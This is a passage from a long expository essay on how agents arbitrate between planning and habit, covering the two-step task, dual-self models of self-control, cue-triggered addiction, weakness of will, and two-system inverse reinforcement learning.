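where c is the effort that planning takes. Kool and colleagues see this as a way around an infinite regress: if the agent has to do a demanding calculation to find out whether planning is worthwhile, it may lose the effort it hoped to save. Here it only looks up two stored averages, so the choice between controllers is itself made much as a habit would make it.

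If the food spoils only once, this agent has no record of planning doing better, so it presses. Suppose instead that it makes one choice a day, the food is bad every fourth day, and it learns each morning whether the food is good. Planning earns 10 on three days and 6 on the fourth, an average of 9. Under habit, the agent presses every day, because one bad day in four never lowers the cached value of pressing below 6, and it averages 8. The agent therefore plans if c is below 1. If all the rewards were five times as large, it would plan if c were below 5.

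### The two-step task

Most of the human evidence comes from a task that Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. Seventeen adults each completed 201 trials, with two choices per trial. They first picked one of two symbols. Symbol 1 led to screen A on 70% of trials and to screen B on the rest, and symbol 2 did the reverse. Each screen offered two more options, which paid money with probabilities that drifted between 25% and 75%.

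Planning and habit lead to different choices after a rare transition. Suppose that a person picks symbol 1, lands on screen B, which rarely follows it, and wins. Someone acting from habit picks symbol 1 again because that choice was rewarded. Someone who plans concludes that screen B has become more valuable and switches to symbol 2, which usually leads there. Under habit, only the reward affects whether the person repeats a choice, whereas under planning the effect of the reward depends on whether the transition was common or rare.

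The participants showed signs of both habit and planning. They tended to repeat a first choice that had paid off, but the kind of transition also mattered, and both effects were highly significant. Of the 17 participants, 14 showed the effect expected from habit, 10 showed the effect expected from planning, and seven showed both. The weight on planning, w, varied widely, with the middle half of participants between 0.29 and 0.59. People also tended to repeat their first choice whatever its outcome, which looks like a habit that uses no stored values.

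The participants' brain scans showed signals of both planning and habit in the ventral striatum. Researchers had previously linked activity there to the habit's prediction errors, but it also reflected the planner's predictions, more strongly in participants whose choices showed more planning. Doll, Simon and Daw later reviewed similar findings and described signs of planning as pervasive in regions that researchers had assigned to habit.

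### Mental load and higher stakes

If planning requires mental effort, a second task should interfere with it. Ross Otto and colleagues tested this in *The Curse of Planning* (2013), which Kool, Cushman and Gershman describe in their review. On some trials of the two-step task, participants also had to remember two numbers that differed in value and printed size. After seeing whether they had won money, they had to say which side had shown the larger value or the larger print. On these trials they relied on habit and showed almost no planning. In another experiment, people also shifted towards habit when researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt a part of the right prefrontal cortex that is important for mental control.

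A memory load also made people in Shiv and Fedorikhin's experiment more likely to choose cake over fruit. But greater impatience could not explain the effect of memory load in the two-step task, because both symbols lead to a possible reward after the same delay.

Load experiments, which give people a second task to do at the same time, cannot show which arbitration rule people use. The second task might make planning less accurate or more effortful, or people might plan whenever they can and the second task sometimes prevents it. Raising the rewards is a better test. Larger rewards do not make a planner's estimates more accurate, so rules based on uncertainty or reliability predict no change in planning, whereas a rule that weighs benefits against effort predicts more of it.

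The original two-step task was unsuitable for this test because planning barely increases reward in it. Kool and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents with different weights on planning and found no systematic relation between weight and reward. Among 197 people who did the task, the correlation between the two was 0.10 and not statistically significant. Planning didn't help because the rewards were too unpredictable and the first choice mattered too little.

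They therefore designed a new task in which each trial begins with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to the first planet and the other always flies to the second, and the payoffs on the planets drift over time. Someone who has just found treasure with a ship from one pair needs a model of where the ships go to use that information when the other pair appears, because habit learning updates the value of each ship separately. In this task, people who planned more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.55 among 184 participants.

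Kool and colleagues then announced at the start of each trial whether the rewards would be five times as large as usual. People planned more on high-stakes trials in the new task, but not in the original task, where planning does not increase earnings. They seemed to consider whether planning would earn them more, rather than simply trying harder whenever more money was involved.

Keramati's rule also has difficulty explaining the result. An agent could scale up the habit's value estimates when told that the stakes are high, which would increase the expected gain from planning. But the rule assumes that planning reveals an action's true value, so it would then predict more planning in the original task too.

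In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) showed that people can learn from experience how useful planning is. They had 140 students play the spaceship game for 125 trials. For one group, the pair of ships changed on 80% of trials, so it often helped to work out where each ship went. For the other group, the same pair returned on 80% of trials, and repeating a successful choice was usually enough. Nobody told the students about this difference. Both groups then played 125 more trials in which the pair changed half the time. The group used to frequent changes planned more, by a modest 0.4 standard deviations, although both groups now faced the same task. This result fits the idea that people store a value for planning itself, since the uncertainty and effort involved in planning were no different for the two groups in the second half.

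### Can the task tell planning from habit?

A person who plans with a mistaken model can look like someone who relies partly on habit. Suppose she wrongly believes that picking symbol 1 improves her chances of winning on whichever screen follows. She picks it, lands on screen B and wins. She now thinks more highly of screen B, which is a reason to switch symbols, but also of symbol 1, which is a reason to pick it again. Over many trials, her choices would show the kind of reward effect that habit produces, even though she used a model for every choice.

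Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that such misunderstandings may account for much of the apparent habit in the two-step task. When they gave people more detailed instructions, the choices came mainly from planning and showed little, if any, simple influence of habit. In an earlier version of this work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), they told 21 people a story about magic carpets and 24 a story about spaceships. Both stories explained why the rare transitions happen, which the usual instructions do not.

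*A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) showed that small changes to the task can also make purely habitual agents produce the pattern that usually indicates planning. An estimate of w therefore depends on the task's design and on how participants understand it.

Other studies suggest that understanding is important but may not be the whole explanation. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant*, support the objection, as their title indicates. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found from mouse movements that people can know how a task works without using that knowledge in their choices, so clear instructions would not make such people plan.

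The experiments on load and stakes are also harder to explain by misunderstanding alone. Having to remember two numbers or being able to win more money should not change a person's model of the task from one trial to the next. But she might use a cruder model when she is distracted, so the load experiment does not rule out the objection. The stakes experiment is stronger evidence, because each ship in the new task always flies to the same planet, which leaves no rare transitions to misinterpret. It shows that people plan more when planning earns them more, but it does not show that they otherwise act on cached values, since they might be using some other shortcut.

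### Are two controllers enough?

Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, argue that researchers see mixtures of planning and habit partly because they look only for those two. A person who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss needs to remember only the last trial, but the usual analysis would probably count this as habit. It also places more complicated patterns, such as switching after two wins or four losses, somewhere on the scale from planning to habit.

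Sensitivity to devaluation does not conclusively show whether an agent is planning or acting from habit either. To respond correctly, a planner has to recognize what it now wants, find a way to get it and carry out the plan. If any of these steps fails, the agent may keep pressing for spoiled food as if from habit. Habitual behavior can also look planned if the agent has a suitable memory. In the example where the food is bad every fourth day, an agent could store one set of values for good days and another for bad days. With practice, it would learn to wait on bad days without predicting what a press would lead to.

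The successor representation is one method that falls between planning and habit. The agent stores which states an action usually leads to, but not their value, and multiplies these predictions by the current rewards when it has to choose. When the food spoils, the agent stops pressing the lever immediately. If someone rewired the lever to deliver something else, the agent would need new experience to adjust, as a habit does.

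Planning can also train the habit. In Dyna, an algorithm the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, the agent uses its model to imagine actions during idle time and updates its cached values as if it had taken them. After three imagined presses for spoiled food, the agent would wait from its first real choice onwards. Daw and colleagues suggested in 2011 that a similar process might explain why the planner's predictions appear in brain activity once attributed to habit.

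Researchers have also begun to study arbitration between pairs of strategies other than planning and habit. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* examines monkeys that can choose an option either by its appearance or by the movement that selects it. Damage to the ventral striatum made the monkeys rely more on the movement.

These objections weaken the measurement of w more than they weaken the distinction between computed and stored values. Collins and Cockburn themselves call the distinction one of the best-defined among theories of two systems, and the lesion studies in rats support it independently of the two-step task. But an agent may have more than two ways of choosing, so a low weight on planning does not prove that cached values accounted for the remaining weight.

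### When the habit overrides a better estimate

The arbitration rules explain differently why an overtrained agent presses for spoiled food. Under the uncertainty rule, the agent follows the habit because long experience suggests that the habit is more accurate. Under the rules that weigh the effort of planning, it follows the habit because planning seems unlikely to improve the choice enough to justify that effort. The planner has therefore not calculated the value of pressing, so the habit is not overriding a better estimate. In both cases, the press is a mistake that results from applying a sensible policy to outdated information.

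A fixed mixture, by contrast, requires the planner's values, so the agent has already worked out that pressing is worth 2 and waiting 6. With w = 0.39, it presses anyway. Saving effort cannot justify this, because the agent has already done the planning. Greater accuracy could justify it if the planner's calculations were unreliable, and the 2005 paper mentions an average weighted by certainty as a softer version of its own rule. But if the weight does not track accuracy, the habit biases the agent against an action it has good reason to think is better.

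The reliability rule can have the same effect for a while, since a habit with a good record keeps its influence until the first press that turns out badly. Kim and colleagues' model assumes that the planner continues to calculate values even when the habit is in control, and they found no sign in people's choices that it stopped. They suspect that the planner does stop in everyday life, because otherwise relying on habit would save no effort. If the planner keeps calculating, a person can know that an action is worse and still take it out of habit.

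## Whether a habit is a short-run self

A person who knows that an action is worse but still takes it out of habit looks much like someone who gives in to temptation. In both cases, the part of her that looks further ahead loses control of her actions, and a memory load makes this more likely. If the habit were the short-run self, Fudenberg and Levine's results would apply to it directly. The table compares the short-run self in their 2006 model with a habit based on cached values.

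| | Short-run self | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| What it maximizes | Utility in the present period | An estimate of the return, which includes later rewards |
| Discount factor | 0 | The same γ as the planner |
| What it knows about an action | Its present utility | What it brought on earlier occasions |
| Response to devalued food | Immediate | Only after the agent presses and gets the bad food |
| What it shares with its counterpart | Preferences over present outcomes | Rewards and discount factor |
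| Cost of acting against it | κ times the present utility forgone | Depends on the arbitration rule; often the effort of planning |
| Later effect of acting against it | None on the cost of self-control | Changes which cached values the agent updates |

### Slips and temptations

The lever example shows how much the difference in knowledge matters. The food has spoiled and is worth 2, waiting is worth 6, and both rewards come at the same moment. A short-run self knows both values and cares only about them, so it waits. The long-run self also prefers waiting, so it has no temptation to resist, and a person in Fudenberg and Levine's model would not press at any value of κ. The overtrained agent presses because its cached value for pressing is still 10.

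Pressing for spoiled food is therefore a slip, an action that is worse for the agent both now and later. A temptation is better now but worse overall, like the cake, which gave a utility of 4 now when the fruit gave 2.

Habit and temptation can even favor opposite actions. In the food-tray task, a short-run self takes the immediate reward of 3, whereas a well-practiced habit favors the later reward of 10. Practice makes the habit favor the later reward, whereas equating habit with the short-run self would imply that practice makes this agent less patient.

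Slips and temptations also respond differently to experience. By the third press for bad food, the cached value has fallen below 6 and the slip stops. The dessert eater with κ = 2, by contrast, takes the cake tonight and will take it again tomorrow. She already knew how it would taste, so eating it teaches her nothing that would change her choice.

Embrey draws a similar line in his review of dual-self models. He says a person may decide poorly because she underestimates how likely a future consequence is or how much it will matter, because she discounts it too heavily, or because she acts without evaluating it at all. He considers the last two substantively different, since someone who discounts heavily has chosen her outcomes, while someone who acts without evaluating them didn't intend them. The habitual press belongs mainly with the unevaluated actions, although the cached value does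 summarize consequences the agent met in the past.

The distinction also affects how to judge the agent's welfare. Fudenberg and Levine propose measuring it by the utility of the long-run self, which includes the pleasure of every short-run self. By that measure, eating the cake does the person some good, and with κ = 2 it is her best choice once she counts the cost of resisting. The agent at the lever loses 4 by pressing and gains nothing.

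### Overriding a habit changes what it learns

In the 2006 model, resisting a temptation has no effect on later ones, but overriding a habit affects what it favors later, because a habit is learned from whatever the agent does. Suppose the food has spoiled, and the planner takes control at the lever and makes the agent wait. Waiting is the right choice, but the agent learns nothing about pressing, so the cached value stays at 10. A month later, the habit would favor pressing for spoiled food as strongly as it does today.

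This matters if the planner is not always in control. Suppose the habit determines the action with probability p = 0.2, the lapse probability. The agent then presses on about one occasion in five, until the third press brings the cached value below 6. Each press loses 4, so the agent loses 12 over about 15 occasions. If the planner had let the habit determine the first three actions, the agent would have lost the same 12 on the first three occasions.

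In other cases an override trains the habit. In the food-tray task, the planner has to make the agent press on the first five trials, after which the habit produces the press on its own. A short-run self would forgo 3 units of present utility every time, so with κ = 1 the long-run self would incur a control cost of 3 on the hundredth trial as on the first.

In their 2012 paper, Fudenberg and Levine assume that using self-control reduces general willpower, which then recovers with time. A cached value, by contrast, belongs to one action in one situation, and it does not recover or decay while the agent does something else.

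### The argument that there is no conflict

If the slip at the lever benefits no part of the agent, perhaps planner and habit are never in conflict in the way that two selves can be. The argument has three steps:

1. Two parts of an agent are in conflict only if they apply different standards, and having different evidence is not enough.
2. The planner and the habit estimate the same return.
3. Their disagreements are therefore errors by one or both of them.

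The uncertainty rule of Daw and colleagues gives control to either the planner or the habit, whichever should be more accurate. That is a sensible way to choose between two sources of information, but it would be an odd way to settle a dispute between two interests. The rule therefore treats planner and habit like two travellers who both want to catch the next train but disagree about when to leave because their timetables are from different years.

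The first premise correctly counts the dessert choice as a conflict, even though Fudenberg and Levine's two selves agree about a great deal. They have the same preferences over present outcomes, and the long-run self wants future short-run selves to do well. Their standards differ only about the future, but that is enough for them to rank cake and fruit differently even if both knew every consequence. If the habit had the planner's information, however, its value for pressing would be 2 and it would no longer disagree with the planner.

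A harder objection to answer is that people with a common aim can still struggle over who is in charge. The traveller with the current timetable has good reason to take over the arrangements, especially if the other refuses to look at it. Similarly, a cached value can't take in new information without a new prediction error. So a planner may gain by restraining the habit even though the two have the same ends. The premise holds for conflicts of interest, but control can be worth having when interests don't conflict.

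The second premise is less secure, because cached values reflect past needs. A rat that learned to press a lever while hungry has stored what food was worth to it then. If it presses after a full meal, one could say that the habit still serves the hungry rat that learned it, which would make the habit something like a former self. A single press is consistent with this description, but the learning rule counts against it, because the prediction error compares the cached value with what the reward is worth now. If the full rat presses and eats, the cached value moves towards what food is worth to a full rat. The habit therefore tracks the same return as the planner, but with a delay.

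The delay is longer when the agent acts less often. With α = 0.25, the latest press determines a quarter of the cached value, and the last eight presses determine about 90% of it. A rat can make eight presses in a minute or so. If a person makes some choice only once a year, her cached value mostly reflects the last eight years, and calling it the view of a former self is less far-fetched.

The premise is false for an agent whose controllers have different discount factors or rewards, and doubtful when a drug distorts the signal that trains the habit.

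Learning removes the disagreements if the food spoils once, as calling them errors suggests. But in the example where the food is bad every fourth day, the habitual agent makes the same mistake every fourth day for as long as the pattern lasts, so an observer might well conclude that it likes pressing.

The learner has no such taste, and no part of it benefits from the bad press. Yet a planner that knows the pattern can predict the bad press as confidently as a long-run self can predict a temptation, and it would give up something to prevent it. The argument therefore shows that a planner and a habit with the same rewards and discount factor have no conflict of interest, but not that their disagreements are temporary or harmless.

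### Cue-triggered mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel's (2004) economic theory of addiction matches habit more closely than the dual-self model does. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* starts from three premises: drug use by addicts is frequently a mistake, experience makes addicts sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and addicts understand this weakness and try to manage it.

In their model, a person is always in one of two modes. In the cold mode she does what she most prefers, taking into account how using the drug now would affect her later behavior. In the hot mode she uses the drug whatever her preferences. The chance of entering the hot mode depends on luck and on her way of life, since a party exposes her to more cues than an evening at home. It also depends on her past use, because using the drug tends to move her into a more addictive state, in which the hot mode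 is more likely. This chance plays the same role as the lapse probability p, except that it depends on what she does.

In *From neuroscience to public policy*, Bernheim and Rangel (2005) describe a brain mechanism that forecasts the pleasure of an action from experience. Dopamine signals correct the forecast when a reward differs from it. If the environment changes, the mechanism cannot adjust its forecasts until the person has new experience. Apart from the emphasis on pleasure, this is almost a definition of habit. Bernheim and Rangel also say explicitly that this mechanism and higher cognition are "not two different sets of 'preferences' or 'selves'" in competition. A person uses both to forecast what she will enjoy, relying on the fast mechanism where the environment is stable and on slower cognition where it is not.

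*Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002), an earlier version, attributes the mistakes to attention. With experience, the brain learns shortcuts that direct attention to some options and consequences and away from others. A person may then fail to choose what she would most prefer because she did not consider it. The economist George Loewenstein had also distinguished hot and cold modes, but in his account a person in the hot mode maximizes a "false" utility function, whereas Bernheim and Rangel give the hot mode no utility function.

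The behavior of addicts offers some support. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% tried, stopping for at least a day, but only 4.7% abstained for more than three months. Many relapse after the worst of the withdrawal is over. Soldiers who had become addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less after coming home than other young male addicts, and Bernheim and Rangel suggest that this was because they met fewer of the cues they associated with the drug. If pleasure alone drove their drug use, it is hard to see why the move should have made so much difference. Some addicts also say they knew they were making a mistake while they were making it.

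The dual-self model can accommodate some of this by letting the control cost vary. Fudenberg and Levine concede that observed choices may not clearly separate regret over a mistake from regret over an action taken when the control cost was unusually high. The two theories make different predictions when the stakes are high. Suppose that using a drug gives 4 more units of present utility than abstaining, and that κ = 1. In the dual-self model, the person resists whenever the later harm, discounted to the present, is above 8. In Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode, she uses the drug however large the harm is. Their addicts still respond to prices and dangers, but they do so in the cold mode, for example by checking into a clinic.

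The hot mode differs from the habit at the lever because experience does not always correct it. If the cached value of ordinary food is too high, eating the food lowers it. An addictive drug triggers the dopamine response directly, so its cached value comes to far exceed the pleasure it gives. Suppose a drug gives pleasure worth 2, its direct effect adds 8 to every prediction error, and abstaining is worth 6. With α = 0.25, the cached value of using the drug passes 6 on the fourth use and approaches 10 with further use. The habit is then permanently mismatched to the person's rewards, although nothing in her surroundings has changed.

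Bernheim and Rangel also say that their mechanism learns only about near-term consequences. That makes it more short-sighted than a cached value, which can come to reflect a distant reward, one step at a time, if the agent repeats the sequence often enough. In this respect their mechanism resembles a short-run self more than the habit does.

Dill and Holton (2014) reject the view that addicts merely make forecasting mistakes. In *The Addict in Us all*, they argue that the psychology of addiction is much like that of ordinary temptation. They rely on the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, who distinguish wanting from liking. In rats, amphetamine injected into part of the brain's reward system increases wanting without increasing liking. Dill and Holton infer that addictive desires are of the same kind as many desires of people who are not addicted, but differ in how people acquire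 them and therefore in strength.

The dispute is over whether wanting something one does not like counts as a preference. If it does, the addict has a conflict of desires. Fudenberg and Levine's short-run self would still describe that conflict poorly, because that self has the same present utility as the long-run self and takes only what is good at the moment. A new user who enjoys the drug fits that description, but a long-term user who gets little pleasure from it and is not relieving withdrawal or a craving is more like the agent pressing for spoiled food.

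### Habits without values

*Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) rejects the assumption, made in all the comparisons so far, that a habit stores values. It returns to an older view in which a situation triggers a response without any evaluation of outcomes. In the paper's computational model, a habit grows stronger because the agent has recently taken the action, whatever the outcome. Reward affects habits indirectly, since other parts of the agent tend to make it repeat rewarding actions, and repetition builds the habit.

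A simple rule of this kind gives each action a strength between 0 and 1. Whenever the agent takes an action, that action's strength moves a quarter of the way towards 1, and the strengths of the alternatives move a quarter of the way towards 0. After twenty presses in a row, the strength of pressing is 0.997. Pressing still makes the habit slightly stronger after the food spoils, because the rule does not depend on the outcome. Only waiting weakens the habit, and after three waits the strength of pressing is 0.42 and that of waiting is 0.58.

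If a habit is a cached value, three presses for bad food end it and waiting preserves it. If it is a habit strength, the reverse is true, so a planner should override the habit at every opportunity to get rid of it. The usual devaluation test cannot distinguish the two theories because both predict insensitivity to changed outcome values, which *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) describes as a hallmark of habit. A better test would let the lever deliver the spoiled food and measure whether the habit fades faster than it would without any food.

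Some evidence favors habits of this second kind. In the two-step task, for example, people tend to repeat their first choice whatever its outcome. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* reviews research from social psychology, animal learning and other fields and concludes that habits do not depend on goals, even implicit ones. Once a habit has formed, the context alone brings the response to mind. This evidence does not rule out cached values, since an agent could have both.

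If Miller and colleagues are right, the second and third steps of the argument against conflict no longer apply, because a habit strength is not an estimate of anything and so cannot be mistaken. The argument then needs restating, but its conclusion becomes stronger. A habit strength does not rank outcomes at all, whereas a short-run self ranks them by how good they are now, so the "doer" in such an agent has no preferences that could conflict with the planner's.

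### Weakness of will

Philosophers face a version of the same question. Weakness of will means acting against one's own better judgement, and it looks impossible on a common view of action, which holds that someone who judges A better than B, and believes she is free to do A, will do A if she does either. The philosopher Julia Haas proposed a solution in *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* (2018), which she summarizes in a contribution to Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*.

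Haas replaces desire with reward and value, as reinforcement learning defines them. She counts three systems that assess actions: the planner, the habit, and the Pavlovian system, which consists of hardwired tendencies to approach attractive things and withdraw from unpleasant ones. Each system partly evaluates the options, and the most accurate one takes control, as under the uncertainty rule, regardless of the value it predicts. A person's planner can therefore rate A above B while another system, which has been more accurate in familiar situations, leads her to do B. If the planner produces her judgements, she has acted against her judgement without contradiction.

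One of Haas's cases comes from Donald Davidson, who posed the modern form of the puzzle. A man in bed remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He thinks it would be better, all things considered, to stay there and get a good night's sleep, but he gets up and brushes them. Haas attributes this to habit, since brushing has been worthwhile on almost all other nights.

A short-run self would stay in the warm bed, but this man gets up out of habit. He acts against both his present comfort and his considered judgement, as the agent does when it presses for spoiled food. Theories that trace weakness of will to impatience cannot explain his behaviour, because he yields to no apparent temptation.

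Her other case, from the philosopher J. L. Austin, is a true temptation. At dinner Austin calmly helps himself to an ice-cream dessert that he should leave alone. In Haas's explanation, the attraction of the dessert triggers the Pavlovian system while the planner is still working through the options. The Pavlovian system cuts off the branch of the decision tree on which he declines, so he never evaluates it. If she is right, the short-run self corresponds better to the Pavlovian system than to the habit.

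In her doctoral dissertation, *Weakness of Will*, Haas (2014) describes the kinds of weakness that different systems produce as psychologically indistinguishable. That would explain why people so easily confuse slips with temptations, and it suggests that introspection is a poor guide to which has occurred.

Her solution depends on how arbitration works. The person must have judged that staying in bed is better, so planning must have produced a result before the habit took over. Under a rule that skips planning to save effort, the man brushes his teeth without having judged against it. If control instead goes to the more accurate system, and that system is the habit, someone who follows it against her own calculation may be deferring to better evidence rather than showing weakness. Haas answers that a habit with a strong record of success can mislead when an important feature of a familiar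 situation has changed. Zina Ward, another contributor to Brains Blog, warns more generally that theories which divide the mind are only as solid as the divisions they rely on.

Explanations based on impatience also have a gap, which Nora Heinzelmann describes in the same discussion. Discounting can explain why a diner who resolved in the afternoon to skip dessert orders it at night, because her preference has changed. It cannot describe a diner who orders dessert while sincerely telling her friends that she would rather have a good night's sleep, because in that framework her choice reveals what she prefers. The dual-self model does somewhat better. With κ = 2, a person can take the cake and truthfully say that the fruit would have been better for her (8 against 5) if resisting the cake had taken no effort.

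### Economic models with both controllers

A few economists have replaced the myopic self in their models with a reinforcement learner. *Think, but Not Too Much* combines this learner with limited willpower. Each decision comes either from an automatic process, which repeats what reward has reinforced, or from a controlled process, which maximizes utility. Using willpower on an early decision leaves less for later ones. People in this model can get stuck exercising no self-control when full self-control would be efficient. They can also waste willpower on early decisions and then give in later. Self-control can thus be a burden even when it overrides a habit learned from reward. That burden can come from the effort of overriding the habit rather than from giving up a present pleasure.

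In *Model-free and Model-based Learning as Joint Drivers of Investor Behavior*, Barberis and Jin (2023) apply planning and habit to saving for the future. Their investor divides money between a safe asset and the stock market to maximize the expected logarithm of her wealth at a later date. Through planning, she learns how likely different market returns are and works out the best division. Through habit learning, she tries a division, sees how the portfolio does and adjusts the cached value of that division alone. She acts on a weighted average of the values from planning and habit.

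The habit learns slowly because it learns only about what the investor did. Suppose stocks rise by 10% while the safe asset earns nothing. With 80% of her money in stocks, she gains 8%, and the cached value of that allocation goes up. The cached value of holding 20% in stocks does not change, although that allocation would have earned 2%. Old returns therefore influence the habit for a long time, whereas the planner gives most weight to recent ones.

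Barberis and Jin use this difference to explain why investors' expectations, as reported in surveys, depend mainly on recent returns, while their stock holdings also depend on returns from many years ago. In the model, only the planner has beliefs, so the habit affects what an investor holds but not what she says in a survey. A rise in the market therefore raises her expectations sharply but changes her portfolio much less.

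In this model, the two controllers are equally patient and nothing tempts the investor, so a gap between belief and action is not a failure of self-control, though a reader used to dual-self models might take it for one. Barberis and Jin also find that the habit can outperform the planner for less sophisticated investors, because it learns slowly and so overreacts less to recent returns.

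## Controllers with different discount rates or rewards

The argument that planner and habit have no conflict of interest holds only if both estimate the same return. A designer can build an agent whose planner and habit estimate different returns, and evolution may have done so. In the food-tray task, pressing a lever leads one step later to food worth 10, while the alternative gives 3 at once. Suppose the planner has a discount factor of 0.9 and the habit one of 0.2. The planner values pressing at 9, but the habit's cached value for pressing approaches 0.2 × 10 = 2 with practice, so even a fully trained habit favors the immediate 3.

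In the devalued-food example, the habit erred because its cached value was out of date. Here the cached value is accurate for the habit's own discount rate or reward, so more experience will not bring it closer to the planner's value. Such a habit behaves like a partly myopic short-run self, although it still learns only from what the agent does.

### The donut and the kale smoothie

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) extends the dual-self model to an agent with a fast, automatic system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2. The agent faces a Markov decision problem, a series of choices in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Its two systems can differ in their rewards as well as their patience, whereas Fudenberg and Levine's two selves share their preferences over present outcomes and differ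 only in patience.

In his main example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut is worth 1 to system 1 and the kale 0. System 2's rewards include keeping to the diet, so the donut is worth −1 to it and the kale 1. The dieter maximizes system 2's value minus a control cost, which is κ times the value that system 1 forgoes. If she is choosing a snack to eat now, the kale has a net value of 1 − κ and the donut −1, so she chooses the kale if κ is at most 2.

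Now suppose she makes a binding choice of a snack that she will eat k steps later. System 2 discounts the rewards by γ₂ per step. System 1 discounts by a smaller factor, γ₁, so the control cost shrinks faster than the rewards. She chooses kale if γ₂ᵏ − κγ₁ᵏ is at least −γ₂ᵏ, which means

κ ≤ 2 × (γ₂/γ₁)ᵏ

The table applies this to a dieter with γ₂ = 0.99, γ₁ = 0.6 and κ = 5.

| Steps until she eats | Kale, net of control cost | Donut | Choice |
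|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | −1.00 | Donut |
| 1 | −2.01 | −0.99 | Donut |
| 2 | −0.82 | −0.98 | Kale |
| 3 | −0.11 | −0.97 | Kale |

She chooses the kale only if she has to commit to a snack two or more steps ahead. In Fudenberg and Levine's 2006 model, γ₁ is 0, so choosing between future snacks has no control cost and committing one step ahead would be enough.

This dieter would pay nothing to have kale added to a later menu, because with κ = 5 she would still choose the donut. A dieter with κ below 2 would pay something for it, but less than the kale is worth to system 2, because choosing it would still take self-control.

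### What system 1 expects

When a plan has many steps, the control cost depends on what system 1 expects to happen later. Peysakhovich considers two versions. A naive system 1 expects the agent to follow system 1's preferences from the next step onwards. Fudenberg and Levine make the same assumption when they measure forgone value in their 2012 paper. A sophisticated system 1 correctly anticipates what the agent will do.

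Suppose the agent can stop or go on at each of two steps, and gets a donut only if it goes on both times. With κ = 0.5, it would stop at the second step, because the control cost of 0.5 is better than the −1 that system 2 assigns to the donut. A naive system 1 still expects the donut at the first step, so stopping there has a control cost of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This is less than the discounted cost of stopping later, about 0.5, so the agent stops at the first step. With a sophisticated system 1, stopping early gives up nothing, since the agent would have stopped anyway, so it has no reason to avoid the second step.

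Peysakhovich finds the same difference on a grid where the agent can walk to either snack, using the discount factors and κ from the table. In both versions, the agent starts in a corner and walks around the donut to the kale, but not by the shortest such route. With a naive system 1, it stays very far from the donut because the control cost of a step away from the donut, by the formula, is 3.2 from the neighboring square but only about 0.7 from four squares away. With a sophisticated system 1, the agent passes much closer.

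These detours are a form of commitment because they keep the donut out of reach when the agent would otherwise take it. Peysakhovich thinks the naive version is more psychologically plausible but leaves the question to experiments.

### Does the algorithm find the best plan?

When system 1 is sophisticated, the best plan from a given state maximizes V₂ + κV₁, where V₁ and V₂ are the two systems' returns from the plan. Peysakhovich offers an algorithm for finding this plan. For each state, the algorithm looks up both systems' values for the states that might follow, picks the action with the highest weighted sum, and records that action's value to each system. It repeats this until nothing changes. He claims that every round improves the plan and the algorithm ends with the best one.

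The claim is correct if both systems have the same discount factor, because the weighted sum is then an ordinary return with a single combined reward. It fails for the dieter in the table. Suppose she starts two steps before the snack and chooses only when she reaches it. From the start, eating kale scores 0.98 and eating the donut scores −0.98 + 5 × 0.36 = 0.82, so kale is better. At the moment of choice, however, the donut scores −1 + 5 = 4 and the kale 1. The algorithm therefore picks the donut, even though kale scores higher from the start.

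No algorithm could fix this, because the plan that is best from the start is not best at the moment of choice. Peysakhovich notes that agents with two discount factors can be inconsistent over time. In this example, his algorithm is still useful because it finds the plan that the agent will follow if it cannot bind itself. If the dieter can rule out the donut at the start, the algorithm compares 0.98 with 0.82 and correctly predicts that she will rule it out.

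### What an observer would infer

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behavior the rewards that would explain it. A designer might use it to build an assistant that learns what a person wants by watching her. Peysakhovich simulated 50 walks from every starting square on the grid and gave the walks and the true discount factors to several such methods.

The method that assumed a single rational agent inferred that the walker liked donuts. Walkers that started close to the donut ate it, and a rational agent would do that only if the donut were rewarding. An assistant relying on this inference would offer a donut to someone who would be better off without one. The judgment that they would be better off rests on the model's assumption that system 2's reward is the person's true utility.

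Methods that assumed the correct two-system agent inferred that only system 1 liked donuts. A method that assumed a naive system 1 inferred the wrong preferences for walkers whose system 1 was sophisticated, but assuming a sophisticated system 1 when it was naive still gave the right order of preferences.

In all of these walkers, both systems plan with a model of the grid rather than act from habit. If someone spoiled the donut and both systems learned of it, system 1 would stop favoring it at once. Peysakhovich suggests that a habit could nevertheless come to resemble his system 1. After a few donuts, the habit would reflect their good taste but not the harm to the diet, because the harm comes much later.

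This is a conjecture, and delay alone does not make it true. A cached value can come to include a distant loss if the agent repeats the whole sequence often enough and has a high discount factor. A loss of 10 that arrives ten steps later lowers the cached value by about 9 when γ = 0.99, but by only 0.06 when γ = 0.6. The conjecture therefore holds only if the habit has a low discount factor or the agent's experience does not connect the harm to the donut.

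### A learner with many discount factors

An agent can have conflicting discount factors without a planner. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, describe an agent made up of many small learners. All of them receive the same rewards, but each has its own discount factor and cached values. The agent acts on the average of their values.

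The design explains hyperbolic discounting, the common finding that value falls steeply over the first stretch of a delay and more slowly after that. A learner with discount factor γ gives a reward d steps away the weight γᵈ. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight is

∫₀¹ γᵈ dγ = 1/(1 + d)

This is a hyperbola, although every single learner discounts at a constant rate.

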